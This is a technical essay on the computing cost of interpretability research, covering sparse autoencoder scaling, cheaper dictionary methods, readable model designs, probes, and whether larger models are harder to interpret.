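Training one dictionary would take a single Nvidia H100 chip about 16 days at 40 percent of its peak speed. Training one of this size for each of the 62 layers would take 1.5 percent of the compute used to train the model. Running the model on the 8 billion tokens adds about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This nearly doubles the compute for a single dictionary but adds little to the total for a full set, because one run supplies the activations for all the layers.

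The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are mostly shorter than this. Only four layers of the 27B model have dictionaries with a million latents, while the longest ones available for every layer have about 262,000. But Google DeepMind trained ten of those for each layer, covering different places in the layer and different numbers of active latents. The ten include transcoders, which imitate what part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. If each dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens, training these alone would cost 3 to 4 percent as much as training Gemma 3 27B. The number of versions researchers want can therefore affect the total cost as much as the length of each dictionary.

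The formula assumes that the chips do the arithmetic for every latent on every token, although nearly all the latents are zero. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Sparse kernels, routines that skip the zeros, avoid most of this work, because a latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction and its weights need no adjustment for that token. However, identifying the zeros requires computing every latent's value, so the first of the six equal parts of the arithmetic remains. Sparse kernels can therefore make training up to six times cheaper, but the cost still grows just as quickly with the number of latents.

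Sparse kernels save more compute when one dictionary spans several layers. To trace a circuit, researchers want a latent in an early layer to help rebuild the activations of all the later ones, since models often spread a feature over several layers. The second table of weights then needs a block for every pair of layers, so without sparse kernels the compute grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind reports that with a variant of sparse kernels by Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square, and the team had to split them across many chips. Even so, it trained transcoders that span all the layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

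### How many latents, and how much text?

A million latents per layer is affordable, but results from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that it is far too few. Templeton and colleagues chose between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which ones had their own latent. This depended mainly on how often the word for the concept appears in text. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A dictionary with 12 million live latents therefore includes most concepts that come up at least once in 12 million tokens. To include a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would probably need about a billion live latents.

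A combination of other latents may still represent a concept that lacks its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Such combinations are good enough for rebuilding an activation, and often for understanding one, but they are less helpful to someone searching a list of features for a rare and dangerous one.

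Larger dictionaries also need more text. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until they stopped improving, and for GPT-4 the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.65. A dictionary with ten times as many latents therefore needed about 4.5 times as many tokens and about 45 times as much compute. For GPT-2 small the exponent was 0.6.

The exponent can't stay below 1 forever, because the text would then grow more slowly than the dictionary and leave each latent with fewer and fewer tokens to learn from. Gao and colleagues note that the number of tokens per latent would eventually approach zero. In the worked example, a dictionary with a million latents trains on 8 billion tokens, and the rarest concept it can resolve appears about 7,600 times in that text. With a billion latents and an exponent of 0.65, the text grows to 690 billion tokens, but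 the rarest concept the dictionary can resolve appears only about 690 times. If a dictionary needs to see each concept a fixed number of times, as Templeton and colleagues assume in their estimate, the text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. The cost then grows with the square of the number of latents, so ten times as many latents cost a hundred times as much.

The table applies these assumptions to Gemma 3 27B and gives the compute required as a share or multiple of the compute used to train the model. The last column assumes that sparse kernels achieve the full sixfold saving.

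| Latents per layer | Tokens | One layer | All 62 layers | All 62 layers, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 billion | 0.024% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 16 million (a billion in the whole model) | 47 billion, exponent 0.65 | 2.2% | 1.3 times | 22% |
| 1 billion | 690 billion, exponent 0.65 | 20 times | 1,200 times | 200 times |
| 1 billion | 7.6 trillion, exponent 1 | 220 times | 13,000 times | 2,200 times |

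The second and third rows differ by a factor of about 900, although both could describe a model with a billion features. The second row assumes that each feature exists in only one layer, so the features can be split among 62 smaller dictionaries. This is too optimistic, because layers pass on most of their information, and dictionaries for different layers would learn many of the same features. The third row assumes that every layer contains a billion features, which may well be too pessimistic. If a billion is the right total, the true cost of a full set probably lies in between. But a billion is Amodei's guess for a small model, and a larger model may have more.

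Even the most favorable of the three complete cases takes more compute than training the model, unless sparse kernels help. Templeton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that getting all the features in all the layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". This was a judgment rather than a calculation, because they had no estimate of how many features there are. They called that much compute untenable and wrote that the field had to find much more efficient algorithms. Their forecast therefore applies to the methods of 2024, and more efficient training methods would lower it.

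### Reusing the same activations

Long training runs also require a lot of storage. At four bytes per number, a single layer's activations for the 690 billion tokens in the third row would fill about 15 petabytes. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) examines whether a dictionary needs fresh activations throughout training or can reuse a smaller set several times.

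They trained dictionaries with about 16,000 to 128,000 latents on the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They fixed the total amount of training at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion tokens and varied the number of distinct activations, from using each activation once to repeating a small set 128 times. Reconstruction quality rose steeply with the number of distinct activations and then leveled off. The researchers counted a result as equally good if the variance explained was within half a percentage point of the best. By that standard, the smallest dictionary, with the longest training, needed only 20 million distinct activations, repeated 64 times, instead of 1.28 billion. This reduced the storage from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. The largest dictionary needed 160 million, repeated eight times.

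Repetition saves only the compute used to run the subject model. It doesn't reduce the training compute in the formula, because the autoencoder still processes just as many tokens. On Gemma 3 27B, repetition would remove at most about 40 percent of the combined compute for a single million-latent dictionary, and about 1 percent for a full set of 62 dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times, and their main experiments are single runs without error bars.

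The study also supports the idea that the exponent will rise. With the longest training, each doubling of the dictionary's size roughly doubled the number of different activations it needed. Larger dictionaries also tolerated less repetition, probably because repeating activations cannot supply a feature that is missing from the stock. If tokens were independent, a feature that appears once in a billion tokens would have an 85 percent chance of being absent from a stock of 160 million. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the small stocks that worked for these dictionaries will be too small for rare features.

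### What more computing power buys

How much better does a dictionary get when researchers spend more on it? For dictionaries trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. The error is one minus the fraction of variance explained. More compute shrinks only the second term, so the error never falls below 0.09.

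The error falls slowly as compute increases. It is 0.24 at C = 10⁻⁵, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and still 0.15 at C = 1, where training the dictionary takes as much compute as pretraining the model. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the second term by about 18 percent, and halving that term takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. Reaching an error of 0.12 would take about 1,700 times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

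The last two figures are extrapolated too far to be taken literally. The fit covers dictionaries that used roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so C = 1 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond it. The curve also fits the smallest dictionaries poorly. Gao and colleagues call measuring progress by reconstruction "arguably unprincipled", because people train dictionaries for their latents, not the reconstruction, and a larger dictionary can reconstruct more easily without having better latents.

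They therefore fitted a second curve to dictionaries trained until they stopped improving. This curve treats the total number of latents and the number that may be active at once as separate variables, and its error floor is higher. With 32 active latents per token, about 20 percent of the variance remains unexplained however large the dictionary is, and with 512, about 16 percent. For 32 active latents, going from 16 million latents to a billion would reduce the error only from about 0.30 to 0.25. A developer can lower the error more cheaply by allowing more latents to be active, but then a person has to interpret more of them at a time.

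With the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute. It would still have been quite capable, because prediction improves slowly with compute. But the test changed only one layer. Using reconstructions at every layer would presumably reduce performance further, since each layer would work with the errors of the ones before it.

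How well a dictionary reconstructs activations is also only an upper limit on how much of them people understand. Gao and colleagues tested their idea of rebuilding activations from written explanations on GPT-2 small, using simple patterns such as a short phrase that activates a latent. In the best case, the model running on the rebuilt activations did better than a baseline that predicts each word from the previous one alone, but most of what the dictionary had reconstructed remained unexplained. More expressive explanations would probably do better but cost more to test.

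### Latents that add no coverage

The scenarios above treat every latent as one more feature. Dead latents are an obvious exception, and better training methods have largely dealt with them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a less obvious exception, which arises when a feature doesn't fit on a single line. The time of day, for example, would naturally form a circle, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. A dictionary can only add up straight directions, so it has to approximate the circle with several latents, each covering one arc.

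Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points on a circle and found that the training loss kept falling slightly as they added latents. With 4, 8 and then 24 latents, the autoencoder divided the circle into finer arcs. A person who already knows about the circle learns almost nothing from finer arcs. But training minimizes the loss, and dividing a common feature again may reduce it more than learning a rare feature for the first time.

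To find out when this happens, they treat training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. Let pᵢ be how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the remaining loss on it when it gets nᵢ latents. The best dictionary then minimizes

Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), where the nᵢ add up to the total number of latents

If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and a dictionary with n latents learns the n most common features. Suppose instead that the loss on a feature falls as k^−β when k latents represent it, and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α). A large α means that rare features are very rare, and a small β means that additional latents keep reducing the loss on a feature for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to n. If β is smaller, it grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). With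 α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary with a thousand times as many latents would find only about 250 times as many features.

A single feature can cause the problem. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature divisible in this way and gave each of the others a single direction. A dictionary with 100 million latents then found only about 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents had gone to the most common one. By the formula, such a dictionary would cost as much to train as one with 100 million useful latents.

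Nobody knows whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody has measured the true frequencies of a model's features or the shapes they form. Michaud and colleagues also found some evidence against it. When the points varied in their distance from the center as well as in their angle, the autoencoders stopped dividing early, and more latents brought almost no benefit. Features in a real model may well vary in strength this way. Any such waste should also be detectable, because latents that share one circle would point in nearly the same direction. The researchers compared each latent with its nearest neighbor in dictionaries for language and vision models. The dictionaries differed, but the comparison didn't settle the question.

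## Can the computing cost be cut, or avoided?

On small models, researchers have trained dictionaries with about a tenth of the usual compute. Even that saving would not make it feasible to find a complete set of features if each layer of a large model holds a billion of them. Developers could avoid much of the computation by building models that are easier to interpret, but the most interpretable models so far are tiny and very inefficient. Answering a narrow question about an ordinary model takes far less compute than finding all its features, but researchers have to know which question to ask.

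### Cheaper dictionaries

Even a small percentage of a model's training compute can be a lot for a research team. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues used 14 GPUs to train dictionaries for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They covered every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. They call training a full suite for a large model "highly resource-intensive".

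One way to save compute is to train fewer dictionaries. Each layer adds its output to the running total it receives, so neighboring layers tend to have similar activations. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary for several layers at once. They measured the angles between different layers' activations on ten million tokens and grouped the most similar layers. For each training token, the dictionary received the activation from one randomly chosen layer in its group, so training a dictionary for the whole group took no more compute than training one for a single layer.

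If A is the compute for running the subject model, T the compute for training one dictionary, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, the share of compute saved is

1 − (A + GT) / (A + LT)

Using fewer groups saves more compute, but each dictionary then has to fit layers that have less in common. Ghilardi and colleagues measured the largest angle within each group and averaged it over the groups. Quality fell faster once this average passed a certain threshold, so they used the smallest number of groups that kept it below the threshold. This saved 54 percent of the compute on the largest model they tested, Pythia 1B, an open research model with a billion parameters. On two smaller Pythia models it saved 53 and 43 percent.

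The loss of quality was small. The unexplained share of the variance rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and explanations written by a language model fitted the latents about as well as before, although this test covered only 64 latents per dictionary. Sharing dictionaries also worked better than giving each layer its own smaller one. For the same amount of computing, replacing Pythia 1B's activations with reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 6.4 percent with shared dictionaries and by 8.1 percent with the smaller ones.

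Sharing a dictionary across layers also reduces the labeling needed for full coverage. Ghilardi and colleagues found that a feature is usually strongest in one layer but also present in the layers around it. With separate dictionaries, somebody would have to label the same feature again for each of those layers.

Researchers can also keep a dictionary for each layer but start its training from a neighboring layer's finished dictionary instead of from random numbers. Ghilardi and others found that dictionaries transfer to both earlier and later layers, though reconstruction gets worse as the layers become less similar. *SAEs Usually Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, a forum post, reports that dictionaries trained on a base model also work surprisingly well on its chat version.

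More computing can be saved by not searching the whole dictionary for every token, which sparse kernels still require. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides the dictionary into N smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small table of weights used to pick the expert likely to suit each activation best. Only that expert processes the activation, which cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of about N. An extra term in the training loss penalizes uneven use of the experts.

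On GPT-2 small, these Switch autoencoders often matched the reconstruction error of ordinary ones with about a tenth of the compute. They needed more latents to do so, probably because no division of features among experts is perfect. If a feature occurs together with features from several experts, each of those experts has to learn its own copy. About 5 to 10 percent of the latents were near-duplicates of another latent, while ordinary autoencoders had almost none. The largest model Mudide and colleagues tried was Gemma 2 2B, and they tested only one of its layers.

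Routing could in principle save more as dictionaries grow. If a team doubled the number of experts whenever it doubled the number of latents, the computation per token would hardly change. But each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so the few examples of a rare feature in the text would be split among several copies of that feature. Experiments on GPT-2 small tell us little about which effect would be larger at a billion latents.

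If the tenfold saving held for Gemma 3 27B and came on top of what sparse kernels save, a complete set of dictionaries would take a tenth as much compute. That would be about 2 percent of the model's training compute, down from 22 percent, if the whole model contains a billion distinct features. If each layer contains a billion, it would be 20 to 220 times the training compute, down from 200 to 2,200 times. Sharing dictionaries among layers might halve that, but no developer could afford even that much compute for a frontier model.

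Some newer dictionary designs need more computation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a method for finding concepts more consistently, but on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, each training step takes roughly 8 to 12 times as much computation as with a standard sparse autoencoder. Other designs shift computation from training to use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries with far fewer weights, because each latent's direction involves only a few of the numbers in an activation. On Qwen2.5-3B, these dictionaries performed worse than ordinary ones, but most of the gap closed when the researchers replaced the encoder, which computes all the latents at once, with a slower procedure that picks them one by one for every activation.

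### Models built to be readable

A dictionary has to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle by training small language models in which most of the weights are zero. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with thousands of others. In the sparsest of the new models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

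To do this, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each table after every training step and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. Dense models are hard to read because they spread each concept over many places, and a neuron with only a few connections can't easily do that.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task, which confirmed that the model relied on it.

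One of these tasks is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention component later locates the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Predicting an unknown error makes their explanation more convincing than if it had only fit the examples it came from. The prediction also held for dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not taken apart.

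The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day interpreting each by hand. The main expense, however, is computing power. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

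Better methods could reduce part of this extra computing time, since many neurons die during training and the software still spends time on the zeros. Another part comes from how AI chips work. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion otherwise, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues argue that even chips designed for sparse models could not fully close this gap, because wiring that can connect any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up space on the chip.

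OpenAI's researchers propose building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3. At 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, the last model would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than GPT-4 took and up to about 60 percent of what Grok 4 took, for a model only as capable as GPT-3, which was released in 2020. Advances in training since then would reduce the compute needed, but the estimate shows why the researchers do not expect such models to reach the frontier.

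The readable models might still help to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers connected a trained four-layer dense model to a new sparse model with "bridges", which convert each model's activations into the other's. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that a computation could begin in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same result. They then switched the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type from double to single and carried the change across to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

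Bridges don't remove the need for heavy computing, because a sparse model that matched everything a frontier model does would have to be about as capable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues conclude that fully interpreting a frontier model this way is infeasible. They suggest instead training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow kind of behavior, such as deception or refusal.

The company Guide Labs has proposed a kind of readable model that needs much less computing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps the transformer dense and adds a concept module just before the step that turns activations into scores for possible words. The module represents concepts as directions and adds them up, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word's score. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept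 to change the output.

The model needs labeled text to learn which direction represents which concept. The company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then trained an annotator that labeled over a trillion tokens. The concept module makes up 4 percent of the 8 billion parameters in the company's largest model, Steerling-8B. On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark scores are within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train.

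Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute to see whether its penalty grows as models do. They tested both the usual type of language model, which predicts one token after another, and a diffusion type, like Steerling-8B, which fills in masked tokens. They report that the module shifted the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty did not grow. All their measures of interpretability improved with compute. For example, larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately and routed more of each prediction through the concepts.

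If these results hold for much larger models, developers could make part of a frontier model readable with almost no extra computing. Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the results holding, expects the module to account for less than 1 percent of the parameters at that scale. But by the usual rule of thumb, Steerling-8B took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took nearly 8,000 times as much.

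The module also explains much less than a weight-sparse circuit does. It identifies the concepts that determine a word's score, but the earlier layers, which work out which concepts to use, remain an ordinary dense network. In OpenAI's sparse models, by contrast, researchers could follow the whole computation from the opening quotation mark to the closing one. The module's library of 33,000 concepts is also tiny compared with the billion or more that Amodei suspects even a small model contains. Anything the library lacks has to pass through the unlabeled part of the representation, where a concept that matters for safety would be no easier to find than before.

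### Asking less

Nobody has to train a new model, or even a dictionary, to check an existing model for one known property. The cost of a probe is easy to estimate for Gemma 3 27B. Suppose a team has 10,000 labeled examples of 100 tokens each. Running the model on this million tokens takes

2 × 27,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The probe has only 5,376 weights, one for each number in the activation, and training it with a hundred passes over the data adds less than a ten-thousandth to the total compute. A single H100 chip could do all of this in a little over two minutes at 40 percent of its peak speed. Training a dictionary with a million latents for one layer takes about 9.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including generating the activations. That is roughly 18,000 times as much compute, and it would occupy the same chip for four weeks.

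The comparison changes if someone wants to check very many concepts. The dictionary takes nearly 60 times less compute per latent than a single probe does, when its total is divided among a million latents. A team with more than about 18,000 concepts to check would therefore use less compute with the dictionary, as long as the latents corresponded to those concepts. Having an AI system as large as Gemma 3 27B read and label the examples for a probe would about double the probe's compute. Neither point matters much to a developer with a few dozen specific worries.

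Another option is to train a language model, sometimes called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are similar, but they always give a general description of an activation instead of answering a particular question about it. The table compares the compute for all three methods on Gemma 3 27B. It assumes that the oracle is a copy of Gemma trained further on a billion tokens, and that each answer is 100 tokens long.

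| Method | Compute to set up | Compute per token examined, relative to running the model | When someone has to choose the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.00002% | Before training |
| Dictionary, a million latents, one layer | 9.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 21% | After training, from the list of latents |
| Activation oracle | 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 100 times | When asking |

On these assumptions, an oracle takes less compute to set up than the dictionary but a very large amount to use, because it has to generate a whole answer for each activation. That is practical for an auditor checking a few thousand suspicious moments, but a probe is the only practical option for a company that wants to check every token its model processes.

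A dictionary for one domain is a middle option between finding a single concept and finding all of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that training on specially selected text gives better access to rare concepts. The link between a concept's frequency and the number of live latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries suggests why. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text, but only in biology texts, which make up a thousandth of the total. It occurs once in a million tokens of biology text, so a dictionary trained on that text might capture it with a million latents instead of a billion. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, without sparse kernels, that would reduce the compute needed for the dictionary from at least 20 times the model's training compute to 0.024 percent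 of it.

Real savings would be smaller, because biology texts also contain ordinary grammar and everyday concepts, which would take up many of the latents. A narrower domain is also not necessarily easier to reconstruct. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of the same size on web text, mathematical text and Python code, and tested each on its own kind of text. The code dictionary explained 72 percent of the variance, the web text dictionary 68 percent and the mathematics dictionary 67 percent.

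When the target is known in advance, methods that need less computing often also work better than dictionaries. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers tried to make Llama-3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The simplest approach is to average the model's activations on text in that language, subtract the average for other text, and push the model in the resulting direction. This scored 84.5, whereas the same approach applied to a dictionary's latents scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole difference. In classification, too, an apparent advantage of dictionaries shrank when researchers compared them with stronger probes on the original activations.

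Methods that need little computation are also limited in what they can establish. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe may find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. This hardly matters for a filter that blocks dangerous requests, because the filter only has to be right about the request, but it is a serious limitation for an investigator who wants to know why a model behaved as it did.

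The greater loss is the chance to find something unexpected. Anthropic learned from its natural language autoencoders that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mistook English-speaking users for native Russian speakers, which nobody would have thought to train a probe to detect.

Developers can combine the two kinds of method by searching broadly during an audit, then training a probe for each worrying concept they find. The search takes a lot of computing, but they need to run it only on selected activations, and each probe then takes minutes of chip time. This saving in computing depends on the audit finding the right concepts, since developers won't train a probe for a danger it misses.

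## Do models become harder to interpret as they grow?

Larger language models seem to need longer dictionaries of features, as OpenAI found when it compared models from the GPT-4 family. It is much less clear that individual features are harder to understand in larger models, and several results suggest the opposite. For current systems, the length of the text they read and write is probably a bigger obstacle to interpreting them than their number of parameters.

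### Longer dictionaries for larger models

Besides GPT-4, Gao and colleagues had a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup. The smallest took roughly a millionth as much compute to train as GPT-4. They trained dictionaries ranging from roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand latents on these models, always allowing 32 latents to be active per token. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

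The slower fall could matter more in the long run. As an invented example, suppose the error falls as n^−0.10 for a small model and n^−0.08 for a large one, where n is the number of latents. Halving the error then takes about 1,000 times as many latents for the small model and nearly 6,000 times as many for the large one. This gap widens as researchers aim for more accurate reconstructions.

Allowing only 32 active latents may exaggerate the effect, because a larger model has wider activations and probably represents more things at once. According to the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, halving the part of the error that extra latents can remove takes about 70 times as many latents when 32 are active, but only about 12 times as many when 512 are active. A fairer comparison might let the number of active latents grow with the model.

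The experiment also covered only one layer, measured only reconstruction, and used stretches of text only 64 tokens long, which Gao and colleagues thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior. They report that many randomly sampled latent activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear concept. They thought that better methods, more latents and more training text might solve this.

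Even if larger models need longer dictionaries, the dictionaries may not take up a larger share of the total compute. Nobody has established whether their cost grows faster or slower than the cost of the models, but the formula for training cost gives a threshold. Suppose a developer builds a model with ten times as many parameters, increases its depth and width in the same proportion, and trains it on ten times as much text. Training the model then takes 100 times as much compute, while the number of layers times the width grows only about 4.6-fold. A full set of dictionaries takes the same share of compute as before if

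latents × training tokens grows by 100 / 4.6 ≈ 22

If the training text grows as the number of latents to the power of 0.65, each dictionary can have up to 6.4 times as many latents. If the text has to grow in proportion to the latents, the limit is 4.6 times as many. So dictionaries become relatively cheaper if a tenfold larger model has, say, three times as many features per layer, and relatively more expensive if it has ten times as many. The GPT-4 experiment doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because a dictionary can reach a fixed error without finding every feature.

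The absolute cost rises in both cases, so the second premise of the argument from cost holds for dictionaries. The threshold matters for the third premise, about supply, because a developer that devotes a constant share of its compute to interpretability could keep up in the first case but would fall behind in the second.

As models grow, finding circuits is likely to get harder faster than learning dictionaries does. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many methods for finding circuits test every candidate connection with a separate intervention. Others learn an adjustable value for each candidate connection, and the number of these values grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Two layers with a million latents each have a trillion possible connections between them, and raising that to ten million latents each gives a hundred trillion.

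### A confusing middle range

A larger model could have more features and still be easier to interpret, if each feature were easier to understand. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, thought this might happen over part of the range of model sizes, according to Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

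On this account, the simplest models are easy to interpret, since a person can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they can't express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Still stronger models can express the proper concepts, so they become clearer again. Olah expected models to keep getting clearer until they reach about human level, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become alien to people. Hubinger thought this final decline in interpretability might not occur if the person inspecting the model had enough help from AI.

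Olah's evidence came from image models. In a reply to *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a later forum post, he wrote that a network for recognizing handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer but very hard with one. He found large convolutional networks for simple images perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, noticeably clearer than those, and InceptionV1 clearer still. But he called these observations unsystematic. He had drawn the curve for a talk around 2017 and asked people not to take it too seriously.

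He also suggested other explanations. The weaker networks may have memorized peculiarities of small datasets, which could produce strange features in a network of any size. Or the later networks may have less superposition. If so, a dictionary should remove much of the difference.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models. InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) was the smallest and oldest, so the study tested whether the improvement Olah had noticed continued in larger, newer models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Over 1,900 people gave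 more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, with little difference between models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. For two models, the researchers made the task harder by choosing new images that activated the unit less extremely. Accuracy dropped sharply, so the 80 percent figure overstates how well people understood the units.

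This is evidence against the second half of Olah's curve, but only over a thirteenfold range of model sizes and only for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes each feature corresponds to one unit. A network that spread clear features over many units would score poorly on it.

The test itself also had a flaw. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it with uninformative examples, replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60 percent of the time for one model and about 54 percent for another, presumably because they could rule out the wrong answer. Relative to these baselines, the model that had scored lower in the original study scored higher.

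Colin and colleagues therefore designed a different test, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it in a new image, or described it in their own words. The study covered six vision transformers, including four foundation models trained on broad data for general use and two older models trained only to classify images. The foundation models scored lower than the older model of the same size, and performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable a model was.

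Five of the six models in this comparison were about the same size, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size. Only the two older models can be compared directly. The larger scored 86 for locating features and the smaller 80, while their scores for plausible descriptions were nearly identical. One pair can't establish a trend, but this result doesn't suggest that larger models are harder to interpret. Interpretability was associated with how locally a feature responded within an image, which depends partly on how a model is trained. DINOv3, a foundation model whose training objective encourages local features, scored about 80, compared with 71 for its predecessor, DINOv2.

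Averages may also hide opposite trends within a model. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) separates neurons that have close counterparts in other models from neurons that do not. The researchers used an AI model to judge what share of each group responded to a single concept. In two families of vision models, this share rose with model size among neurons with counterparts and fell among the rest, and the researchers report a consistent trend in language models. An auditor might therefore find the concepts a larger model has in common with other models easier to recognize, and its peculiar ones harder. That would be a problem for safety work if a model's dangerous tendencies are among its peculiarities.

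### What happens in language models

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that Olah's curve applies to language models. In an exchange quoted in the post about the "valley", he noted that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that language models might still be entering the valley, in which case larger ones would later become easier to interpret. This is possible, but the hypothesis is then difficult to refute, because nobody has specified how capable a language model must be before the improvement begins. Olah himself thought that superposition was the main difficulty in language models, and that they differed from image models in this respect.

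Another commenter suggested looking at how much capability people can explain in total instead of what share. Researchers can explain almost everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. In a larger model, they might explain much more even as the explained share fell toward zero. The falling share matters for enumerative safety, but the growing total may be enough to answer a question about one known behavior.

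In some later results, too, larger language models look easier to work with. *SAIF* (2025) looked for features that represent instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. In Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with about 16,000 latents yielded almost no interpretable instruction features, while one with about 65,000 worked well. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, even the smallest available dictionaries were good enough.

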